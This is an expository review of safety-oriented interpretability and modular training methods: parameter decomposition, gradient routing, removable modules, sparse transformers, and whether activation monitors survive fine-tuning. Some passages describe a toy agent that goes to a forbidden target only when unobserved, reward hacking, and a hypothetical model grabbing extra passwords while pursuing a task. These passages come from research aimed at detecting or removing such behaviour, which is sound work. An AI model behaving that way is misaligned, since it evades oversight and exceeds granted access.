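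A small set of subcomponents can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents give it 0.895, because the researchers removed the mechanisms that would favour other words. In the worst case, those six give it less than 0.0005. The 150 subcomponents kept under the strict test still give it 0.443 in the worst case.

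In a LessWrong post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that such results cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove parts at random or all at once. The doubt is reasonable when someone uses a subnetwork to decide what is safe to remove, but a small subnetwork can still show one way the model could reach an answer.

Even the larger sets are incomplete explanations. The researchers estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but these estimates don't specify how the second subcomponent would respond to other inputs. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the estimates alone.

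### Making emoticons look surprised

If the subcomponents are real mechanisms, editing them should have predictable results. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Replacing the token after every colon would not work, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active on the first character of an emoticon and rarely elsewhere. They chose one, left its reading direction v alone, and replaced its writing direction u with

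u′ = −α w

where w is the direction of length 1 that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v · h is negative when this subcomponent is active. The edit needed no training and made the model predict "o" after the characters on which the subcomponent was active. The researchers measured success only on those characters, so the result doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed.

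To measure off-target effects, they recorded how much the output changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all other text. They compared the edit with LoRA adapters they had trained to predict "o" while leaving the surrounding tokens unchanged. Near emoticons, adapters trained on ten examples had smaller off-target effects than the edit, but elsewhere they had larger ones. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better in both places.

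Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edit's off-target effects are similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They tried only one simple way of editing, and another layer processes the edited output before the model answers, which may add to the side effects. The experiment shows that an engineer can sometimes work out a useful edit from the weights, but it gives no reason to expect such an edit to have smaller side effects than ordinary fine-tuning when good training examples are available.

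### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to preserve the network's output under every possible removal of unused mechanisms. They reason that, in superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output. Most of this noise normally cancels, as it does with overlapping features, but a search that removes only the mechanisms with negative effects would leave the positive ones to add up. The output could then change even though the model was not meaningfully using any of them.

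The researchers would rather exclude such mechanisms from an explanation than list thousands of pieces with tiny effects. They propose judging robustness by the removals people would realistically make. For example, an engineer erasing some of a model's knowledge of biology would choose pieces that matter for biology, and that choice is very unlikely to match the random noise in an unrelated text.

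This is a good argument for everyday editing, but it doesn't fully excuse the poor worst-case results. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same pattern of removals on all 128 texts in a batch to stop it from exploiting noise in a single text. A pattern that does severe damage across the whole batch probably exploits a more systematic flaw. The researchers expect that much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how robust explanations must be before they can be safely combined.

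### Larger models and later criticism

In their LessWrong post, the researchers describe the method as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One reader objected that it depends on each mechanism mattering for only a few tokens. The researchers replied that it can find mechanisms that are almost always active, such as attention to previous tokens, but would have trouble separating several mechanisms in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. It would also have trouble separating mechanisms that always occur together.

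Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a somewhat larger model by splitting only the weights it needs for chosen inputs. Everything else goes into Δ, which stays switched on for other text. The model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. The inputs were two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to the two completions erased both completions, with almost no effect on other text.

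Vigouroux and Sharkey then exchanged the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its output on most other tokens hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a successful removal, because the pieces had not been trained to be exchanged. They also decomposed the model using only the two lines. Removing the resulting pieces had large side effects, which supports the worry about decomposing GPT-2 on two sentences.

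The paper cautions that short memorised sequences are easy to edit. The parts the method found also depend on the chosen inputs. In the four-layer model, the method needed only 77 subcomponents for the two lines of Python, while the full decomposition activated 1,708 for the same lines. If two mechanisms always occur together in the chosen text, the method can merge them into one part.

The researchers also used the method to isolate everything the same four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. With only these subcomponents, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other languages and on English. The researchers could not erase CSS by deleting all 1,638, because many are also used for other text. However, removing some individual subcomponents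 harmed CSS prediction and left other languages nearly unchanged.

Redundancy is a harder problem. If either of two pumps can supply a fire protection system, a search for the smallest sufficient set of equipment will list only one pump. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network with two attention layers that could each do the same copying task, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment but not in the Python one. A developer who used such a decomposition to erase dangerous knowledge could leave a working copy behind.

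Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) tested the Goodfire method on single matrices from three models, the largest with eight billion parameters. In one test, another language model had to pick the odd one out of five text excerpts, four that activated one subcomponent and one that activated a different subcomponent. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In a second test, the researchers removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change stayed confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the change was no better confined than if they had removed random subcomponents.

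| Model | Odd one out, Goodfire method | Odd one out, Cao's method | Editing score, Goodfire method | Editing score, Cao's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the Goodfire subcomponents were close to meaningless by the first test, even when Cao and colleagues ignored weak activity, a step that had greatly improved the scores in the original paper. The comparison is limited because Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they decomposed one matrix at a time with their own training settings. Still, the results count against the claim that the Goodfire method is nearly ready for large models.

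Cao's method ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations, like those a sparse autoencoder finds, and switches the piece on only when that feature is present. It also checks the result at the output of the matrix instead of at the end of the model, which gives training a clearer signal in deep networks. Its edits were still far from precise, and on the largest model most of the total change fell on features that the researchers had not targeted.

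Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that unused pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. They got more understandable pieces in larger models but did not show that an engineer could safely remove the unused ones.

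## Training a network so that its functions stay separate

Researchers use parameter decomposition to search a trained network for parts that nobody designed. A developer can instead decide before training which weights should hold a function, much as avionics engineers assign memory to each program before loading it. If the function turns out to be dangerous, the developer can delete those weights.

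### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method behind most of this work. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer gives each example a mask that limits where the network can learn from it. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x; θ)

Here m(x) has one entry for each weight, which is 1 if example x may change that weight and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

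Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. A second network that received only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Routing can also affect examples that the developer did not label. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, an effect the researchers call absorption. They suggest that once the designated part has learned a feature, it helps to predict related text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct and makes them less likely to learn the feature.

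Absorption matters because developers rarely have complete labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about trees and forests. When some of these stories lacked labels, deleting the designated neurons removed more of this ability than data filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. But the model also became worse at predicting other stories, and the researchers acknowledged in the comments on a LessWrong post about *Gradient Routing* that their approach "hurts performance a lot" in this setting.

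A larger test had a similar problem. Deleting the weights designated for virology from a 700-million-parameter model raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology papers (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the virology knowledge with two examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The designated weights had therefore held some knowledge specific to virology, but the rest of the network also depended on them.

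### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this dependence. They divide the training data into three groups:

| Training examples | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the designated weights | All except the designated weights |
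| Unlabelled | All | All |

On harmless examples, the network makes its predictions with the designated weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero permanently. Shilov and colleagues also mask the weights' gradients directly. The original method blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let unwanted examples change some of the other weights.

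They tested the method on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

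The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It was better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, because it had learned from articles about them. Its general knowledge suffered slightly. Shilov and colleagues put the loss at the equivalent of 5% of the training compute in one part of their paper and 6% in another.

The researchers then tried to teach biology back to each model. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 training steps to match a model that had never lost the knowledge. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on an unwanted subject, needed only 50. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because its general ability was slightly weaker. When they compared it with less-trained filtered models of equal general ability, its advantage over the model without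 biology articles disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

### Wrong labels and leakage

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled, so training on those stories could change any weight. After deleting the designated weights, they estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match the remaining ability in Spanish. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text.

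In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. Its leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. With data filtering it is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every example the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although these are all very small models.

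A low percentage can still be too high for safety, because 965,000 tokens is as long as several novels and a dangerous piece of knowledge may take up much less space. Shilov and colleagues also measured success mainly by the loss on text, which may not show whether someone could use the remaining knowledge.

### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. They add small MLPs beside the main one in each layer, with one for each restricted subject. The output of this part of the layer is

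h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other E's are the added modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a developer can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run. A trusted virologist might get a version with the virology module, while the public gets one without it.

The models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, though each of the two largest sizes had only one run. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching on all four modules did not reduce performance on any of the modules' subjects, so the modules interfered little with one another.

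They also repeated the experiment with labels on only half the data. With the module for a subject turned off, the model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model trained with data filtering instead did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. Some of the remaining ability is general knowledge of language, which helps on any subject.

The separation in these models is deliberately incomplete. In the experiments on models with 800 million parameters, half the batches on restricted subjects could also change the main network. This made the model better at those subjects when their modules were on, but it also meant the model kept more of that knowledge when they were off. Developers can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

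### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These methods require developers to train a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to separate hazardous knowledge in three already trained mixture-of-experts models, whose routers choose a few experts for each token. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the router used much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts, and ordinary text only the original ones. Extra penalties trained the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. They then deleted the new experts and used a light form of RMU to target any hazardous knowledge that remained.

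The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns give the scores after the researchers fine-tuned the cleaned model on general instructions, either without the new experts or with them temporarily reattached.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | After clean-up | Fine-tuned without the experts | Fine-tuned with the experts, then deleted |
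|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |

Deleting the new experts removed specific knowledge. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of original experts barely changed the score. But most of the hazardous knowledge was still elsewhere in the model, and the clean-up accounted for much of the removal.

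Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, because reattached experts absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the second-to-last column is a better guide to what would happen after release. Scores there rose by 22 to 35 points, even though the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, but remained lower than those of models treated only with RMU, which scored between 61% and 82% after the same fine-tuning.

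The method also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Compared with the original models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 5.2 points for Qwen3.5 (from 82.4% to 77.2%), 4.0 points for Intern-S2 and 5.6 points for Gemma 4. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than 3 points for Qwen3.5, but this compares the modified model with and without its new experts. Most of the lost points were in biology and health subjects. However, removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, and the score recovered to 69.9% only after fine-tuning.

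### Weight-sparse transformers

A developer can also limit the connections inside a network without deciding what each part should do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then interact with only a few others, like a machine component with a few neighbours.

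To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task, replacing the activations of all the others with their averages. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. An engineer could examine all 41, but examining every connection would be impractical for a similar part of an ordinary model.

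Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They had correctly predicted a failure of the whole model by studying one part, which is the purpose of analysis by parts.

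Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work. A year later, Barez and colleagues reported that researchers still struggle to keep such models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

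Later results are mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active MLP neurons instead of the number of weights, and finds that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity of this kind. This approach may need less compute, but it leaves the connections between neurons dense.

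In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that they could misdescribe the model. The search found a circuit of about 30 components even for a nonsense task, completing sentences about boys with "is" and sentences about girls with "when". In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one, because they relied on a shortcut that worked only on the examples used for the search. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. The search removes all unused components at once, which is the weak test that Bushnaq and colleagues rejected for parameter decomposition.

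Limiting connections also does not guarantee separate functions. According to Roland and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to form clusters with little interaction between them, which made the circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised.

### Trained and enforced partitions

A memory management unit blocks every forbidden write while a program runs, including writes that no tester anticipated. Gradient masking gives a similar guarantee only during training, when it stops a labelled example from changing protected weights. It doesn't control what the network stores in those weights when it trains on other examples, and it does nothing after training ends.

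Deletion is also exact, since weights set to zero can't affect the output. In one respect it is stronger than a memory partition, because the deleted part is no longer in the system. But deletion guarantees only that those weights are gone. The remaining weights may have learned some of the same knowledge, so developers have to test how much is left. A leakage of 0.7% for Spanish stories is weak evidence about the leakage for another subject or a larger model.

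A learned router can't replace a hardware check. In Intern-S2, the experts that Jin and colleagues added for hazardous biology still received about 20% of the routing weight on ordinary text. The router sends each token to experts based on patterns it learned in training, so an unusual request may not go to the experts the developer expects.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to enforcement at run time. The method leaves the model unchanged and adds gates, small networks that multiply selected activations by a number between 0 and 1. These numbers averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on text about the unwanted subject and 0.79 to 0.85 on other text. The gates operate on every token, but training determines when they close. The knowledge remains in the model, so anyone who can remove the gates can recover it.

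An engineer can update one avionics program and rely on the same hardware to protect the others, but fine-tuning a network can change the weights on both sides of a trained partition, as the results for the removable experts show. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the usual training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen or weaken their modules. A developer would therefore have to measure the separation again after each round of training.

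### Which functions developers can label in advance

All the methods that assign functions to weights need examples labelled by function. Labelling by language or school subject is fairly easy, because a person or a classifier can usually tell from the text. But some knowledge that helps to make vaccines also helps to make weapons, so no method can delete all the weapons knowledge and keep all the vaccine knowledge. Even simple tasks can overlap. Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained to compress only the digits 0 to 4 could also represent 5 to 9 well.

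Honesty is much harder to label. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda by two of the developers of gradient routing, points out that a sentence's honesty depends on what the model believes. "The meeting is on Tuesday" is honest if the model believes that, but a lie if it believes the meeting is on Wednesday. The right label could change during training as the model learns more. A model also needs to know the true date to lie about it, so honest and dishonest answers rely on much of the same knowledge.

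Cloud and colleagues separated two behaviours in a toy setting. A simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and could end at a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or at a ghost, which they did not. The researchers could observe and label the outcome in only a small share of episodes, and the agent could tell which ones. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts when it was observed and to go to a nearby ghost when it was not. With gradient routing, the labelled episodes trained a separate module for each destination. When the researchers switched off the ghost module, the agent went to the diamond whether or not it was observed.

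This is encouraging because the modules learned the right division from incomplete labels. But the two behaviours had visible and mutually exclusive outcomes, and the diamond module could act sensibly alone. *Selective modularity* suggests training a model so that it learns reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score its work, in one module, and then deleting that module. Developers would still need to recognise enough cases of reward hacking to train the module, and the agenda does not settle how to define a disposition or how networks represent one.

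Developers also have to think of a hazard before they can label it. Before Betley and colleagues' experiment, few people would have labelled insecure code as a danger to a model's whole character. A developer who had routed that code to a removable module would have done so to remove a programming fault.

According to the agenda, failed attempts to separate functions can help researchers judge which modules are worth looking for. If developers can't separate two functions even when they train for it, similar modules are unlikely to have formed by chance in an ordinary network. This inference depends on the quality of the training method, since a better one might separate them.

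## Whether discovered modules could support a subsystem-level safety analysis

A developer who finds modules in a trained network might hope to analyse them as engineers analyse the pumps and valves of a chemical plant. The argument that this would work has five premises. Four are the usual conditions for analysis by parts: the modules cover the whole network, interact only through known and bounded interfaces, behave in normal use as they did when researchers studied them, and survive retraining and fine-tuning. The fifth is that every hazard arises in a particular module or at an interface between modules. Engineers rarely have to defend the fifth for a chemical plant, because a leak or a fire always has a physical location, but a harmful behaviour in a network may not arise in any particular module or interface.

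### The case for concepts as interfaces

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed this kind of analysis for the networks that road vehicles use to recognise objects in camera images. They suggested splitting a network at a layer where people can name what the activations represent. A concept such as "foot" is embedded in a layer if the activations along some direction closely track whether the image contains a foot. The part before the split would turn pixels into concepts, and the part after would turn those concepts into a decision.

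An engineer following the procedure identifies the concepts the network has learned and deletes its weak connections. The engineer then works out which of the remaining connections lead into the concepts and which lead out of them, splits the network there, and retrains the pieces if they no longer work well. Finally, the engineer assesses the safety of each piece. In a pedestrian detector, for example, software might check the second piece against the rule that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian.

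Dividing a network is attractive because small pieces are much easier to assess. Schwalbe and Schels write that the effort of arguing for a network's safety grows exponentially with its size. If the effort doubled with every layer, a ten-layer network would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units of work, and two five-layer pieces would take 2 × 2⁵ = 64. This saving depends on the interface being complete. If the second piece also uses information that none of the named concepts describes, the engineer has to study the two pieces together.

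Their experiment tested only whether concepts can be read from a network's activations, and they did not split the network or assess the pieces. They took a small network that classified traffic signs with 98.2% accuracy and looked for the digits on speed limit signs. A simple detector that read the activations could tell image windows with the target digit from windows without it about 91% of the time. When they used such detectors to locate the digit "3", the best version scored 0.473 on a scale where 1 means the predicted and true areas match exactly.

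One broader reason to look for modules and interfaces is that parts of a network that exchange information need a common format, so an analyst who understood one format could interpret everything that passes through it. Some AI safety researchers also compare networks to the brain, where scientists linked regions to language and memory long before they could explain how those regions work. If a network had a region for deception, a developer could delete it without understanding its contents, then retrain the network to recover any useful abilities it had lost. Goodfire is confident that its parameter decomposition finds real computational structure.

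### What an unexplained remainder does to a safety claim

Current methods leave much of a network unexplained. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with sparse features. When the model ran entirely on the replacements, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a single prompt, but only by adding a correction at each layer and copying the attention patterns from the original run. The corrections contain whatever the features fail to capture, and copying the attention patterns leaves unexplained how the model selected which earlier text to use.

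*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that even in networks designed to be understood, only 12% to 31% of the weights had a single short description of what they were for. The other 69% to 88% may have longer descriptions, but an analyst would still have to find them.

The unexplained part of a model can contain a serious hazard even if it has little effect on the average loss. Suppose it causes a harmful output at one token in a million, and leaving it out changes the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then changes by 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, leaving out the unexplained part changed the loss by 0.01, a thousand times as much. The average loss therefore can't rule out the harmful behaviour, which would occur a thousand times a day in a service that produced a billion tokens a day.

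Aircraft inspectors also leave gaps, but they know which bay they couldn't see into and which systems run through it. Someone analysing a network can measure how much of it is unaccounted for without knowing what any of that part does.

One such gap can greatly weaken a safety case. In a seven-part argument like the one Barrett and colleagues analysed, an assessor with 99.3% confidence in six parts and 80% confidence that the unexplained remainder is harmless would have an overall confidence of 0.993⁶ × 0.8, or about 77%, compared with 95% if confidence in all seven parts were 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to rank such doubts by how much they weaken the main claim, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve them. Doubt about an unexplained remainder would greatly weaken the claim but take a lot of work to resolve.

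A developer could avoid the problem by deploying only the explained parts. Barez and colleagues describe research on fine-tuning a language model so that its activations consist only of features from a fixed sparse autoencoder. This would remove the unexplained remainder but might make the model less capable. The analyst would still have to understand all the features and how they interact.

### Average and worst-case limits on interaction

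Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unused pieces of their model, and they were able to make it perform worse than random guessing. Removing pieces at random did far less damage. A safety analyst has to decide whether the worst-case result or the random one matters.

Physical engineers usually choose a standard between the average case, which would be too weak, and the worst imaginable case, which would be impossible to meet. For example, they design a bulkhead to withstand a fire of a stated temperature and duration, then argue that worse fires are rare enough to accept.

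The average is also too weak for a public language model, because some users search for inputs that make it misbehave. Fine-tuning is also a search, since it changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. But the worst-case removal test is too strict in one respect, because a user can change a model's activations but can't delete arbitrary sets of its weights. A model could therefore fail the test and still behave safely on every possible input.

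The most relevant limit would be the largest effect that one module can have on another, across every input the system accepts and every change its developer plans to make. This limit is hard to establish. Mathematical methods can certify that some small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer, but according to the National Academies, these methods cover few kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

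Some candidate modules don't meet even the average standard. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts that seemed to contribute most, and they defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with single neurons.

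They then measured how much of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and whether ablating a task's circuit harmed that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The table gives the results for two ways of estimating each part's contribution.

| Parts | Estimation method | Share of an example's circuit in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
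|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLPs recur, but they serve nearly every task. An analyst who gave each one a row in an FMEA table would have to list almost every function in every row. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but different examples of the same task use different neurons, so the analyst would have no fixed list of parts. Sparse autoencoder features in one model gave results close to those for neurons.

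Addition was the one encouraging exception. The heads and MLPs that belonged only to its circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. But addition has an exact definition and may need mechanisms that the other tasks don't, so it is probably a poor guide to behaviours such as honesty.

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour on a task can also stop doing so when the wording or format changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models (2026)* compared 136 pairs of variants of four tasks. The circuit for one variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. An analyst who studied a mechanism on one kind of prompt could not assume that it did the same job on another.

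### Whether modules survive retraining

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, object to discovered modules on different grounds. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, distinguishes a program's architecture from its units, the components that programmers can develop separately. They argue that if one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, the unit level "no longer exists". They accept that someone might find parts with distinct functions inside the network, but argue that training created those parts and that retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily. They regard the network's layers as a generic machine for running whatever training produces, and recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end networks.

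*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a similar claim by comparing copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. The study covered 26 small architectures, most of them with 50 copies each. It matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper layers, the heads that varied most between copies also tended to matter more than others in the same layer. The residual stream varied much less than the heads. A training method that keeps weights small made the heads more alike across copies.

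Other comparisons also found regularities. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research (2025)* found that attention heads that attend to the previous token usually formed after about 1,000 training steps in every copy, but their positions varied. *Embryology of a Language Model (2025)* found that four separately trained copies of a small model had very similar large-scale structure. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)*, earlier research followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

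Retraining therefore tends to produce similar parts in different places, rather than rearranging the network arbitrarily as Salay and colleagues feared. An FMEA row for "head 7 in layer 5" would be useless after retraining, but one for "the heads that attend to the previous token" might still apply once someone had found those heads again. Having to find them again is manageable if developers retrain from scratch only when they build a new model, since aircraft makers also repeat their analysis for a new design.

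Some of the apparent instability comes from the search for modules, not from the network. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model, often fewer than half of the features recur. Li and Subramani used two estimation methods to find circuits for the same task, and the results had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. One of those methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped more, at 0.56. Better methods can reduce this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs (2026)* introduced one that gave more consistent circuits across different samples of the same data. *Certified Circuits (2026)* reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 runs on each of 100 image classes. But finding the same circuit repeatedly in one network is no evidence that the circuit will survive further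 training.

Fine-tuning is a more urgent test because developers do it often. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis (2025)* found that fine-tuning on mathematical tasks changed the connections in a circuit two to three times as much as it changed the components. This complicates analysis by parts, which relies on a fixed list of interfaces. An engineer who found the old parts still in place could wrongly conclude that the old analysis still applied.

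The information a safety monitor uses seems to survive fine-tuning better. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect unsafe requests from the activations of four models, then applied them unchanged to later versions of those models. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees during further training. A rotation of 30 degrees leaves cos 30° ≈ 0.87 of the separation along the old direction, which can be enough for the old classifier to keep working.

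Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random unsafe request a higher score than a random safe one. On XSTest, the main set of test prompts, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results for a wider range of monitors. After updates that only stored the weights at lower precision, AUC fell by 0.05 or more for at most about 3% of the monitors. It fell that much for about 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, and for 54% after fine-tuning combined with lower-precision storage. Across all the updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for monitors that detect private information and 8% of cases for monitors that detect requests a model should refuse.

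The two studies agree more than they seem to. Duan's most stable monitor used XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos trained on, so persistence may depend mainly on what the monitor detects. Duan also found that a monitor retrained on the updated model usually recovered most of its lost accuracy, which shows that the information had moved rather than disappeared. Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without new labels.

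These results support checking and repairing monitors after each update. They are weaker evidence for treating the monitored direction as a module, because a direction can remain readable while the weights that use it change. The company responsible for a safety case may not know when to repeat the check. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

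### Whether deception or power-seeking has a location

Even if researchers found modules that met all the conditions for analysis by parts, they would still have to connect those modules to hazards. The harm from a model's false statement depends on who acts on it and what the model can control, so a module could be at most one cause of a hazard.

The cause of deception may not lie in any single part of a model. To deceive someone, a model needs to represent what is true and what that person believes, and to choose words that will change the belief. A teacher needs the same abilities to correct a misunderstanding. Deception could therefore come from a combination of mechanisms that each work normally, just as Mars Polar Lander probably crashed even though every component met its requirements. Power-seeking could arise in the same way. A model told to keep a website running might obtain extra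 passwords because they would help, using the same planning that would lead it to make a backup.

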